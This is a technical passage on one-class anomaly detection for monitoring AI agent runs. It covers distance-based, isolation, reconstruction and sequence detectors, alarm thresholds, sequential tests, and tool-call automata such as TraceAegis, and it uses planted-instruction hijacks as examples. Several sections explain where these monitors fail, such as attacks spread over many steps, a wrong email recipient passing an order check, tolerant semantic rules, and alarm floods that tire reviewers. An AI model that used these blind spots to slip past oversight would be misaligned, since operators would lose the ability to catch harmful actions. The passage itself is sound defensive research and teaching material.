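- If a unit's output has a non-zero upper or lower limit, large weights can hold it near that limit for every training input, and the unit then acts as a bias term for the next layer.

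To prevent this, they fix the centre at the untrained network's average output, remove all bias terms and use activation functions without such limits. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two alternatives that allow bias terms. One penalises the network when its outputs vary too little within a training batch, and the other injects noise. A very low training loss is therefore a reason to check whether the outputs still vary.

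*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among the method's deficiencies, and also objects that the centre and radius come from rules of thumb instead of the optimisation. Even when the network avoids collapse, the training objective pulls benign examples towards the centre without spreading them evenly around it, as *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out. The sphere can therefore contain a large empty region, and an attack that lands there looks normal.

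Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on attacks against an image classifier rather than an AI agent. They trained detectors on 780 photographs of stop signs, then tested them on 270 normal signs and 20 that an algorithm had altered to fool the classifier. Deep SVDD reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.79 for an autoencoder (described below) and 0.68 for the one-class SVM. Results varied by about 0.03 between training runs, so the lead over the autoencoder means little.

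### Distance from benign runs

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a run is from the average, taking into account how the measurements vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average benign run. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. In the example, calls have a variance of 10, writes have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 6. Inverting the matrix gives a simple formula. If a run has a more calls and b more writes than average, then

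D² = a² − 3ab + 2.5b²

For the hijack, a = −3 and b = 1, so D² = 9 + 9 + 2.5 = 20.5 and D is about 4.5. For the large job, a = 6 and b = 4, so D² = 36 − 72 + 40 = 4 and D = 2. The middle term reduces the distance when calls and writes rise together and increases it when they move in opposite directions. If we instead divided each measurement by its own standard deviation and had no middle term, the distances would be 1.1 for the hijack and 2.8 for the large job.

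Using this distance is equivalent to fitting a multivariate bell curve to the benign runs, as the review by Ruff and colleagues explains. Eight runs are far too few to fit that curve reliably, but if the fit were exact, about 14% of benign runs would lie beyond the large job's distance and about 1 in 28,000 beyond the hijack's.

The method also assumes a single cluster. If an agent does only quick lookups and long reports, the average falls between them, so a medium-sized run gets a score near zero even though nobody has seen one before. The method needs more data as the number of measurements grows. Describing each run with 768 numbers, a common size for text representations, requires estimating about 295,000 variances and covariances.

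Nearest-neighbour methods score a run by its distance to the closest benign run, or to the k-th closest, without assuming that the benign runs form any particular shape. They need enough benign runs to fill the normal region, and eight are too few. The hijack is 2.24 from its nearest neighbour and the large job is 1.41 from its own, so the hijack correctly scores higher. But four of the eight benign runs are also 2.24 from their nearest neighbour, so any threshold that catches the hijack also flags those four. With k = 3, the large job wrongly scores higher than the hijack, at 6.4 against 3.0.

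The local outlier factor, a refinement from 2000, compares a run's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own neighbours. In a simplified version with one neighbour, a run's score is the distance to its nearest neighbour divided by that neighbour's distance to its own nearest neighbour. Each benign run scores 1. The hijack scores 1.6 because it lies near a crowded part of the data, while the large job scores 0.6 because it lies in a sparse part.

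All these distances except Mahalanobis depend on the units of measurement. If the defender also recorded each run's duration in milliseconds, differences in the thousands would outweigh any difference in writes. Ruff and colleagues deliberately make this mistake in their review's thyroid example. Their one-class SVM reached an AUROC of only 0.84 on the validation set, which they took as a sign that they had forgotten to rescale the measurements.

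### Isolation by random cuts

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, measures how easily random cuts separate a run from the others. To build a tree, the algorithm picks a measurement at random and cuts the training runs at a random value between the lowest and highest. It repeats this within each part until every run is alone. A new run then follows the cuts down the tree, and an unusual run tends to reach the end sooner. The score is

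s(x) = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts over all trees and c is the average expected for a training set of that size, about 3.44 for eight runs. An ordinary run scores about 0.5, and a run that takes very few cuts scores close to 1. The inventors recommended 100 trees, each built from a random sample of 256 examples, so the method stays cheap on large datasets.

Averaged over all the trees that the eight runs allow, the hijack takes 3.3 cuts and scores 0.51, while the large job takes 2.4 and scores 0.61. The large job wrongly scores higher because each cut uses only one measurement, and the large job is extreme in both measurements while the hijack is extreme in neither. A defender could correct this by adding the share of calls that are writes as a third measurement, but would have to suspect in advance that it mattered. That share is 80% in the hijack, 50% in the large job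 and at most 50% in the benign runs.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code. After training on benign runs, it should rebuild similar runs well and others badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original run and x̂ is the rebuilt one. The method assumes that normal data lie near a line or surface with fewer dimensions than the data themselves.

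In the example, a simple autoencoder that compresses each run to one number learns the line that best fits the eight runs. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, would find the same line. It passes through the average run and rises by 0.62 writes per call. The autoencoder reconstructs the hijack as 6.3 calls with 1.9 writes, an error of 5.9. The error is 0.06 for the large job and at most 0.72 for the benign runs.

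But the line continues beyond the range of the benign runs. If a runaway agent makes 100 calls with 60 writes, its run lies almost exactly on the line, and the network reconstructs it with an error of 0.01, lower than for most benign runs. Its Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, would be 29. The autoencoder has learned how calls and writes are related, but not the range of values they take in benign runs. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of benign runs but doesn't penalize it for other runs, so an anomaly that follows the same pattern as normal data can get a low score.

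The length of the code also affects the score. If the code had two numbers, the network could copy its input, and every run would have an error of zero. But the network would always return the average run if the code carried no information, and the score would then be the run's distance from that average. Ruff and colleagues consider choosing the right amount of compression the main difficulty in detecting anomalies with autoencoders.

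### Predicting the next event

All the methods so far treat a run as a fixed list of numbers. A sequence model instead estimates the probability of each event given the events before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole run. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that each step has its own anomaly score:

−ln P(e₁, …, eₘ) = −Σₜ ln P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

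Suppose a model trained on benign runs gives these probabilities to the three steps of the hijacked email run:

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch messages | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Search the inbox | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Send an email | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Whole run | 0.0027 | 5.91 |

The email accounts for most of the total, so the score also shows which step to investigate. The method assumes that benign runs follow a fairly predictable order and that the training data include the usual variations.

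Researchers developed this approach on system logs, the event records that software writes as it runs. DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues published in 2017, trained a recurrent neural network on logs of normal operation to predict the type of the next log message. It raised an alarm if the actual type was not among the model's top few predictions. This can give a different result from a probability threshold, because a message type with a probability of 0.01 could still rank second and pass if the model gave another type a probability of 0.98.

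LogBERT, published in 2021, hides random events in normal sequences and trains a network to predict them from the events on both sides. It flags a sequence as anomalous if too many of the hidden events are missing from the network's top predictions. A second training objective pulls the representations of normal sequences towards a common centre, as in Deep SVDD. Using events on both sides gives the network more context, but the detector has to wait for the later events. A model that uses only earlier events can raise an alarm before an agent emails a stolen code.

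*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to logs. It reports that methods like LogBERT reduce the need for labels but still require carefully dividing logs into sequences and calibrating the detector to control false alarms as software changes. Some newer systems search a store of normal sequences for the nearest match instead of making predictions. The review concludes that the strongest systems use large language models mainly to explain, check or enrich the output of a lightweight detector.

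The review also shows that little of this work is one-class detection. About three in five of the anomaly detection studies it tabulates are supervised. It uses the label "semi-supervised" for detectors trained mostly or only on normal data, such as LogBERT, but also for FastLogAD, which generates pseudo-anomalies for training. Most studies use the same few public log collections, but their results are hard to compare because some analyse raw messages while others analyse simplified templates or numerical representations.

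### From step scores to a run score

When a model scores each step, the defender must decide how to combine the scores. Averaging them prevents long runs from scoring highly just because they have more steps, but it can hide a single bad step.

Suppose a hijacked run has 50 steps, and the model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.8 and the malicious email a probability of 0.01. The average step score is 0.31. A benign run of the same length on a less predictable task, where every step has a probability of 0.7, averages 0.36, so the hijacked run looks more normal. Adding up the scores gives the same ranking, with totals of 15.5 and 17.8. Detectors that average numerical representations of events have the same problem, because one event in 50 contributes only 2% of the result.

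Taking the maximum solves this problem. The hijacked run then scores 4.61 and the benign run 0.36, however many ordinary steps surround the email. DeepLog's rule works similarly if a single unexpected message is enough to flag a sequence.

The maximum is also biased, because a long run has more chances to include a rare step. If one benign step in 1,000 scores above 4.6 and steps are independent, 0.3% of three-step runs will exceed that score, compared with 5% of 50-step runs and 39% of 500-step runs. A single threshold for all runs would therefore produce most of its false alarms on long runs. Extra alarms matter because security analysts already struggle to pick out genuine threats among them, according to Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*.

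Attacks can also spread their unusual behaviour over several steps. If an attacker extracts data in ten moderately unusual calls, each with a probability of 0.1, no step scores above 2.3. The maximum would look unremarkable, although the ten scores would add up to 23. Averaging the few highest scores or adding up the scores within a short window is a compromise between using the maximum and using the total. Each requires another setting, the number of scores or the length of the window, and the best value depends on how attacks unfold.

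### Choosing a method

In their review, Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on altered images of handwritten digits and on photographs of factory defects, and no family of detectors was best on every test. When the digits were brighter than usual, a deep one-class detector had an AUROC of 0.14, while the other eight all reached at least 0.99. When the digits were a different size, the same deep detector had the best result, 0.80, and seven of the others did worse than chance. A detector that simply fits a bell curve to the normal examples was close to perfect on several kinds of alteration.

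These rankings come from images, so they may not carry over to agents. But they show that the best method depends on the kind of anomaly, and a defender with only benign runs cannot test which method would detect attacks best. The defender can still check whether benign runs are distributed the way a method assumes, and consider which attacks that method would miss. Each method also needs an alarm threshold, and a high score means only that a run is unusual.

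| Method | Input | Score | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVDD and one-class SVM | A fixed list of measurements | Position relative to a boundary | Training grows at least with the square of the number of runs | A boundary that is too loose, or a badly chosen γ |
| Deep SVDD | Measurements or raw data that a network can process | Squared distance from a centre in the network's output | Training a network, then one pass per run | Collapse to a constant output, or empty space inside the sphere |
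| Mahalanobis distance | A fixed list of measurements | Distance from the average, adjusted for covariance | Low with few measurements | Several clusters of normal behaviour, or too few runs to estimate the covariances |
| Nearest neighbours | Any data with a distance measure | Distance to the closest benign runs | No training, but the detector must store and search past runs | Sparse benign data, or measurements on different scales |
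| Isolation forest | A fixed list of measurements | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a run | Low, even with many runs | Unusual combinations of individually ordinary values |
| Autoencoder | Measurements or raw data that a network can process | Reconstruction error | Training a network, then one pass per run | Accurate reconstruction of anomalies |
| Next-event prediction | An ordered sequence of events | Negative log-likelihood of each step | Training a sequence model, then one prediction per step | One bad step lost in an average, or false alarms on long runs when using the maximum |

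## Setting the alarm threshold without attacks

A detector needs a threshold to turn its scores into alarms. Benign runs are enough to choose a threshold with a known false-positive rate, but not to estimate how many attacks it will catch. In the earlier bell-curve example, the same threshold caught 92% of one kind of attack and almost none of another. Even a detector that scored runs at random could have a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, but it would catch only 1% of attacks.

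The usual method is to score benign runs held out from training and set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. With 1,000 runs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. Using training runs instead would make the threshold too low, because a detector usually fits them better than new ones. In a nearest-neighbour detector, for example, every training run is at distance zero from its own stored copy. A threshold based on those distances would be zero, and nearly every new run would raise an alarm.

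### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a more exact version that works with any one-class detector. The defender sets aside n benign runs as a calibration set and compares each new run x with them:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration runs with a score of at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

Here s(x) is the anomaly score, and a high score indicates abnormal behaviour, as in *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026). The detector raises an alarm when p(x) is at most α, the false-positive rate the defender will accept. If 4 of 999 calibration runs score at least as high as the new run, p(x) is 5/1,000, or 0.005, so the detector raises an alarm at α = 1%.

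This holds because a new benign run and the 999 calibration runs make 1,000 scores, and the new run is equally likely to have any rank among them. It therefore lands in the top ten 1% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores. Ties can only lower the false alarm rate.

The ranks are equally likely only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent runs of the same agent on the same mix of tasks are exchangeable. If the agent got a new model in February, calibration runs from January and new runs from March may not be.

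With n calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so testing at the 0.1% level takes at least 999 runs. With fewer, the detector can never raise an alarm. With exactly 999, it raises one only when a new run scores higher than every calibration run, so the highest-scoring calibration run sets the threshold. If that run was an unnoticed hijack, an identical hijack will tie with it and raise no alarm.

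The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets a defender might have collected. For any one set, the true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 runs and a target of 0.1%, about one calibration set in seven gives a true rate above 0.2%. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread shrinks with the square root of nα, so halving the spread takes four times as many runs.

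A defender who wants more assurance about the one calibration set they have can use the method in *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). It sets a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ, and it needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) benign runs. For a rate of 0.1% with 90% confidence, the minimum is 2,302 runs instead of 999.

### Checking every step

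An operator who wants to stop an attack in progress has to score the run after each step, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If each step has a 1% false-positive rate and steps are independent, the share of benign 20-step runs with at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Steps in a real run are not independent. An agent working on a strangely formatted file may produce unusual calls until it finishes with the file. This tends to bunch false alarms into fewer runs, so the share of runs with a false alarm could be as low as 1%. That share can't exceed 20%, however the steps are related.

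Dependence between steps in the same run causes more trouble during calibration. Fifty benign runs of 20 steps give 1,000 step scores, but the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 1,000. One unusual run could supply the ten highest scores and set the threshold by itself.

Testing repeatedly without correction can produce many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitors language models that grade other models' output for changes in their grading. A standard test, repeated as new data arrived, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

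The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of checks. For a 1% rate over 20 steps, each step gets 0.05%. This works however the steps depend on each other, but the operator must know the maximum length of a run in advance. Conformal testing at 0.05% also needs at least 1,999 calibration runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest step score from each benign run and set the threshold from those maxima. This works because a run raises an alarm at some point exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. Each run contributes one number, so dependence between its steps does not invalidate the threshold, and the detector can still raise an alarm in the middle of a run. However, the limit on false alarms applies to benign runs as a whole, and long runs will still have more than their share of them.

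### Sequential tests

Sequential tests accumulate evidence as a run proceeds. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor α-valid if the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α.

One such monitor tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at each step that the run is not benign. The odds are fair for benign runs, so the gambler can't expect to profit from them. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α on a benign run to α. For a 1% limit, the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler has at least 100 units. Statisticians call the gambler's running total an e-process.

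Suppose 10% of benign steps count as "unusual". An unusual step multiplies the gambler's money by 5 and any other step multiplies it by 5/9, which is fair because 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1. Three unusual steps at the start of a run turn 1 unit into 125, which passes the alarm threshold of 100. But if the run begins with ten ordinary steps, the money falls to about 0.003, and it then takes seven unusual steps in a row to reach 100, so a hijack late in a run could be over before the alarm.

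The gambler can split the stake into 20 equal parts and start betting with a new part at each of the first 20 steps. The guarantee still holds, and five unusual steps in a row are now enough to trigger the alarm wherever in those 20 steps they begin. A single malicious email still can't trigger it, because the monitor checks only whether a step is unusual, not how unusual.

The odds must also be fair given everything that has happened so far in the run. If the step after an unusual one in a benign run is also unusual half the time, the gambler's money grows by an average factor of 2.8 at that step, and the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. A defender would have to estimate how likely unusual steps are after each kind of history, which takes far more data than estimating a single overall rate.

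*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies this approach to a compromised server that leaks a model's weights. The method uses only benign responses, one set to define unusual events and another to estimate how often they occur. Its guarantee holds only if the prompt distribution, model, hardware and serving software are the same during calibration and monitoring, and if there is a period when the operator knows that the server is not compromised.

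The fastest-growing bet uses a likelihood ratio, which can't be estimated from benign data alone. To detect agents that are heading for a wrong answer, Sadhuka and colleagues need labelled failures to learn how scores differ between successful and unsuccessful runs. But they set the threshold using only successful runs, so a one-class detector could set its threshold the same way. Because they only estimate the ratio, a threshold of 1/α is no longer guaranteed to work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) adds that a threshold set from calibration data can be much less conservative than 1/α and so catch more failures.

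### When most alarms are false

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because benign runs vastly outnumber attacks. Let π be the share of runs that are attacked, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Out of all runs, a share πD are attacks that raise an alarm and a share (1 − π)F are benign runs that raise one. Precision is therefore

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

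The table applies this to 10,000 runs, with 80% detection and 1% false positives.

| | 2% of runs attacked | 0.1% of runs attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 200 | 10 |
| Attacks that raise an alarm | 160 | 8 |
| Benign runs | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| Benign runs that raise an alarm | 98 | About 100 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The number of false alarms barely changes, but there are far fewer attacks to detect. Catching every attack in the second case would raise precision only to 0.09. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to 0.44. Abbasi and colleagues measured the same effect on agent traces, where their detector had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 0.076 at a 2% attack rate.

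Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. He imagined a site with a few dozen users that logs a million audit records a day, including ten records from each of two intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. At 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2%.

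Axelsson's figures are so severe partly because he counts small groups of log records, and counting an agent's steps has a similar effect. If one run in 1,000 contains a hijack and the hijack takes one step out of 20, only one step in 20,000 is malicious. A false-positive rate therefore means little without its unit, such as per step or per run.

Operators rarely know the attack rate, but if they review runs in batches, they can still limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among flagged runs. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps this rate to at most a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values of the m runs in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k runs with the lowest p-values.

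Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works on average over calibration sets. Other methods fail, such as Fisher's test, which combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. Its nominal error rate is 5%, but the true rate is 20.5% when the batch is large and three times the size of the calibration set.

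The procedure needs a lot of benign data when attacks are rare. With 10,000 runs and q = 10%, flagging a single run requires a p-value of at most 0.00001, and therefore at least 99,999 calibration runs. Flagging eight requires p-values of at most 0.00008, and therefore at least 12,499 calibration runs. An alarm counts as false only if the run came from the benign distribution, so a harmless task of a new kind counts as a correct discovery, even though it wastes the reviewer's time.

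### What an alarm costs

The right false-positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking the action can prevent harm, but it can also stop legitimate work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. It is a language-model classifier rather than a one-class detector, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. If every block ended the session and errors were independent, a session with 200 checks would have a 55% chance of ending because of a false alarm. Instead, the agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and tries another approach. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

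Retrying would probably help less with a one-class detector. An agent that can't use one command can often find a safer one, but if the user's request is unusual, every way of carrying it out may look abnormal. The year-end audit from the earlier example would keep triggering the alarm.

**Pausing for confirmation** lets a person approve legitimate work that was flagged, if they read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still,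 the decline within sessions is consistent with frequent prompts wearing people out.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how this fatigue affects safety. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. Sending the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the guard sent only the riskiest 64%. The assumed fatigue makes it best to send less than 100% of actions, so the simulation doesn't show what share is best for real people. It does show how an attacker could exploit a sensitive detector by triggering dozens of harmless alarms before the malicious action.

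Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of the 290 reports it examined to automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Asking users to approve whole plans may work better. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

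**Queuing the run for later review** interrupts nobody, but the agent may already have emailed the security code to the attacker by the time someone looks. It mainly takes up reviewers' time. In the table's second case, reviewing 108 alarms at ten minutes each takes 18 hours and uncovers eight attacks. The value of that work depends on how much damage early discovery can prevent. Drawing on studies of industrial plants, Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false, although nobody had yet tested this in computer security.

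A defender can choose the false alarm rate, α, without attack data by considering how many false alarms the team can review. A team that processes 10,000 runs a day and can review 20 false alarms could set α at 0.2%. Another option is to assign a penalty to each kind of mistake, but the result then depends heavily on the penalties. Turan weighted the worst kind of missed action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to the reviewer.

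### How attacks get back into the threshold

Researchers often use known anomalies to choose the threshold for a detector trained only on normal data. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) describes two ways to do this: set the threshold so that the share of the test set flagged matches the share known to be anomalous, or try many thresholds and keep the one with the best F1. The paper recommends the best-F1 threshold for comparing detectors fairly. That is reasonable, but a defender without recorded attacks can't find that threshold.

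Suppose half of a test set consists of attacks with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, as in the earlier bell-curve example. The threshold with the best F1 is about 2.16. It catches 97% of the attacks and gives an F1 of 0.97, but flags 3.1% of benign runs. In a deployment where one run in 1,000 is attacked, precision would be about 3%. A test set with different attacks, or a different share of them, would give a different threshold.

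*FedAD-Bench* (2024) warns that changing the number of anomalies in a test set can manipulate F1. It still picks the threshold that gives the best F1 on a separate validation set with the same share of anomalies as the test set. Using a separate set avoids tuning on the test examples, but the threshold still depends on labelled anomalies.

Labels can also affect the detector's other settings. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) trained one-class detectors on data with all anomalies removed, but used labels to choose their settings, and acknowledges that the detectors are "not truly unsupervised". A related problem arises when developers tune and test a supervised system on the same attacks. Anthropic reports that its full classifier misses 17% of 52 dangerous actions, but it used the same 52 actions to adjust the classifier's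 first stage, so the miss rate on new actions may be higher.

Setting the threshold on the benign half of the test set is a milder shortcut. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports detection rates at false-positive limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, with thresholds taken from the same 1,140 negative sessions used for evaluation. The attacks don't influence these thresholds, but the thresholds are fitted to those sessions, so the false-positive rates may not hold for new ones. The paper describes its results as descriptive and not calibrated for deployment.

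Attack examples are still useful for measuring the detection rate if the features, settings and threshold are already final. If a disappointing result leads the researcher to add a feature and test again on the same attacks, those attacks have become tuning data.

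## Learning the permitted order of tool calls

An agent with a narrow job tends to repeat the same steps, so a one-class detector can learn the usual order of the agent's tool calls and raise an alarm at the first call that does not fit. Forrest and colleagues did much the same with system calls. Because the detector can check each call before it runs, a defender can use it to block an action as well as to find a hijack afterwards.

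### An automaton from four runs

Suppose a customer-support agent has five tools: read a ticket, look up an order, issue a refund, send an email and close the ticket. Someone has checked four runs and found no attacks:

1. read → email → close
2. read → look up → email → close
3. read → look up → refund → email → close
4. read → email → read → look up → email → close

In the fourth run, the agent emailed the customer to ask for an order number, then read the ticket again when the answer arrived.

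A finite automaton consists of states and the permitted transitions between them. Each tool call moves it from one state to another, and a call with no permitted transition raises an alarm. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, start with a prefix tree, which has a separate state for every distinct opening of a run. The four support runs give 14 states. This tree accepts only sequences that it has already seen, so they then merge all states that end in the same tool. That leaves six states, one for the start and one for each tool, with eight transitions:

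| Last call | Permitted next calls |
|---|---|
| None (start of run) | Read |
| Read | Look up, email |
| Look up | Refund, email |
| Refund | Email |
| Email | Read, close |
| Close | None |

Merging lets the automaton accept some runs that were not recorded. For example, if a customer sends a missing order number and then gets a refund, the run is read → email → read → look up → refund → email → close. None of the four training runs has this exact sequence, but each of its transitions occurs in at least one of them.

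Suppose a ticket contains a planted instruction to issue a refund immediately. The agent reads the ticket and calls the refund tool. Every refund in the benign runs followed an order lookup, so the automaton rejects the call, and a gateway could block it before any money is paid out.

A different ticket tells the agent to send the order details to the attacker's address. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, sends the email and closes the ticket, as in the second benign run. The automaton accepts every call because only the recipient is wrong, and the sequence doesn't include recipients. Catching this attack requires checking the arguments. More generally, tool metadata is a poor substitute for content. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, even supervised detectors that used only metadata reached an AUROC of 0.64 on unseen tasks.

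For this agent, the source of an address would be a better check than a list of past recipients, which would reject every new customer. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records whether each argument's value came from the user's prompt or from the result of an earlier call, and whether that earlier source was trusted. An address from the company's customer database would then look different from one in the text of a ticket, even if the agent had never used either before. A one-class detector could use the same record of sources, although Agent-Sentry as a whole is not a one-class detector, since Abbasi and colleagues list a trained classifier and a language-model judge among its possible components.

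### How many runs it takes

An automaton can also give each call a score. Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of tool a in state q from the training runs:

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + α) / (C(q) + α|A|)

Here C(q, a) counts how often a followed q, C(q) counts all the calls that followed q, and |A| is the number of tools. Setting α to 1 adds one imaginary observation of each possible transition, so no transition has a probability of zero.

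In the four support runs, a refund followed one of the three lookups, which gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(3 + 5), or 0.25. No refund followed any of the five ticket readings, which gives (0 + 1)/(5 + 5), or 0.1. These scores barely separate the legitimate refund from the hijack. With 400 runs in the same proportions, the probabilities would be 0.33 and 0.002.

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs are enough to observe every permitted transition. If there are r transitions, each appearing in at least a share p of runs, and runs are independent, the automaton contains all of them with probability at least 1 − δ after

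N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

runs. For SWE-agent, a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 1% and δ = 5% give 693 runs. If the rarest legitimate transition occurred in only one run in 1,000, the requirement would be about 6,900.

Collecting more benign runs can't establish that a missing transition is forbidden. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that positive examples alone are not generally enough to identify the exact set of sequences a process can produce. An automaton built from traces describes only what an agent has done, so blocking everything else relies on the closed-world assumption that Sommer and Paxson criticised.

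Cleaning the data can make this worse. Cho and colleagues drop any transition that occurs only once in the training runs, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes accidental transitions, but in the support example it would also remove the only route to the refund tool.

Across 12 public datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states and accepted nearly every step of the runs held out from training. On the datasets used for a shuffling test, they also rejected at least 99.9% of sequences made by shuffling real runs. This shows that order matters, but it is weak evidence that the automata would detect attacks, since an attack that needs only one extra email changes a run far less than shuffling does. The automata were built to predict when agents would fail at their tasks, and the training data included failed runs.

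In one of their results, a single automaton built from the runs of four language models accepted every step that each model took on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. This is encouraging for security because the tools, tasks and prompts seem to have shaped the order of calls more than the choice of model did.

### How much history to keep

The support automaton's state records only the last call, so it also accepts a run with two refunds: read → look up → refund → email → read → look up → refund → email → close. A hijacked agent could use this run to pay the same customer twice.

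A longer memory fixes this but has a drawback. The table compares the double refund with the legitimate run in which a customer first has to supply an order number.

| Calls remembered | Refund after a missing order number | Double refund |
|---|---|---|
| One | Accepted | Accepted |
| Two | Accepted | Rejected |
| Three | Rejected | Rejected |

An automaton that remembers the last two calls flags a return to the ticket after a refund and an email, because no benign training run contains that sequence. One that remembers three calls also flags a refund after email → read → look up. This is a false alarm, because the sequence is legitimate but missing from the training runs. Remembering more calls divides the same runs among more states, so more legitimate transitions go unobserved.

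### TraceAegis: levels, units and rules

TraceAegis, the detector by Liu and colleagues, avoids some of these false alarms by identifying which tools are interchangeable. In their clinic example, the agent looks up symptom keywords, gets a recommendation, and then collects a checklist from one or more of 18 departments.

TraceAegis first assigns every tool to a level. A tool's starting level is its earliest position in any normal trace. Where traces contain the same tools in different orders, the algorithm moves tools up to a shared level, and it keeps revising the traces until no level changes. In the clinic, the keyword tool ends up on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and the departments on level 3. The departments share a level because a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort might visit orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

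The levels make it possible to split a run into execution units, short chains that take one tool from each level. A run that visits orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units:

- keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics
- keywords → recommendation → psychiatry

There are 18 × 17 = 306 ways to visit two different departments in order, but all of them are made from the same 18 units, so the detector can cover normal behaviour with far fewer traces.

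A language model then turns the units into rules. For each unit, it names the main behaviour and extracts one set of conditions from each tool call. A further prompt merges units that have the same tool sequence. For example, if one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the merged rule is that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis splits a new run into units in the same way and applies two checks. The structural check raises an alarm if any unit did not appear in the normal traces. If all the units are familiar, the semantic check uses a language model to judge whether their conditions match the rules. A run in which a patient with foot pain goes to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the structural check but fail the semantic one.

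The semantic check is deliberately tolerant. Its prompt instructs the model to accept a set of conditions if at least one item resembles an item in the rule, and to ignore unrelated terms that don't affect the main behaviour. This prevents false alarms over wording, such as "chest discomfort" for "chest pain", but an attacker might be able to hide a harmful argument next to a normal one.

The structural check works only if the job has levels. On the four support runs, the published algorithm would put reading, looking up, refunding and emailing on a single level, because the fourth run returns to the ticket after sending an email. The units would then be pairs such as refund → close and email → close. The hijacked run that issues a refund without looking up the order contains only familiar pairs, so the structural check would miss it, although the simple automaton caught it, and the semantic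 check would have to catch it instead.

### How well TraceAegis works

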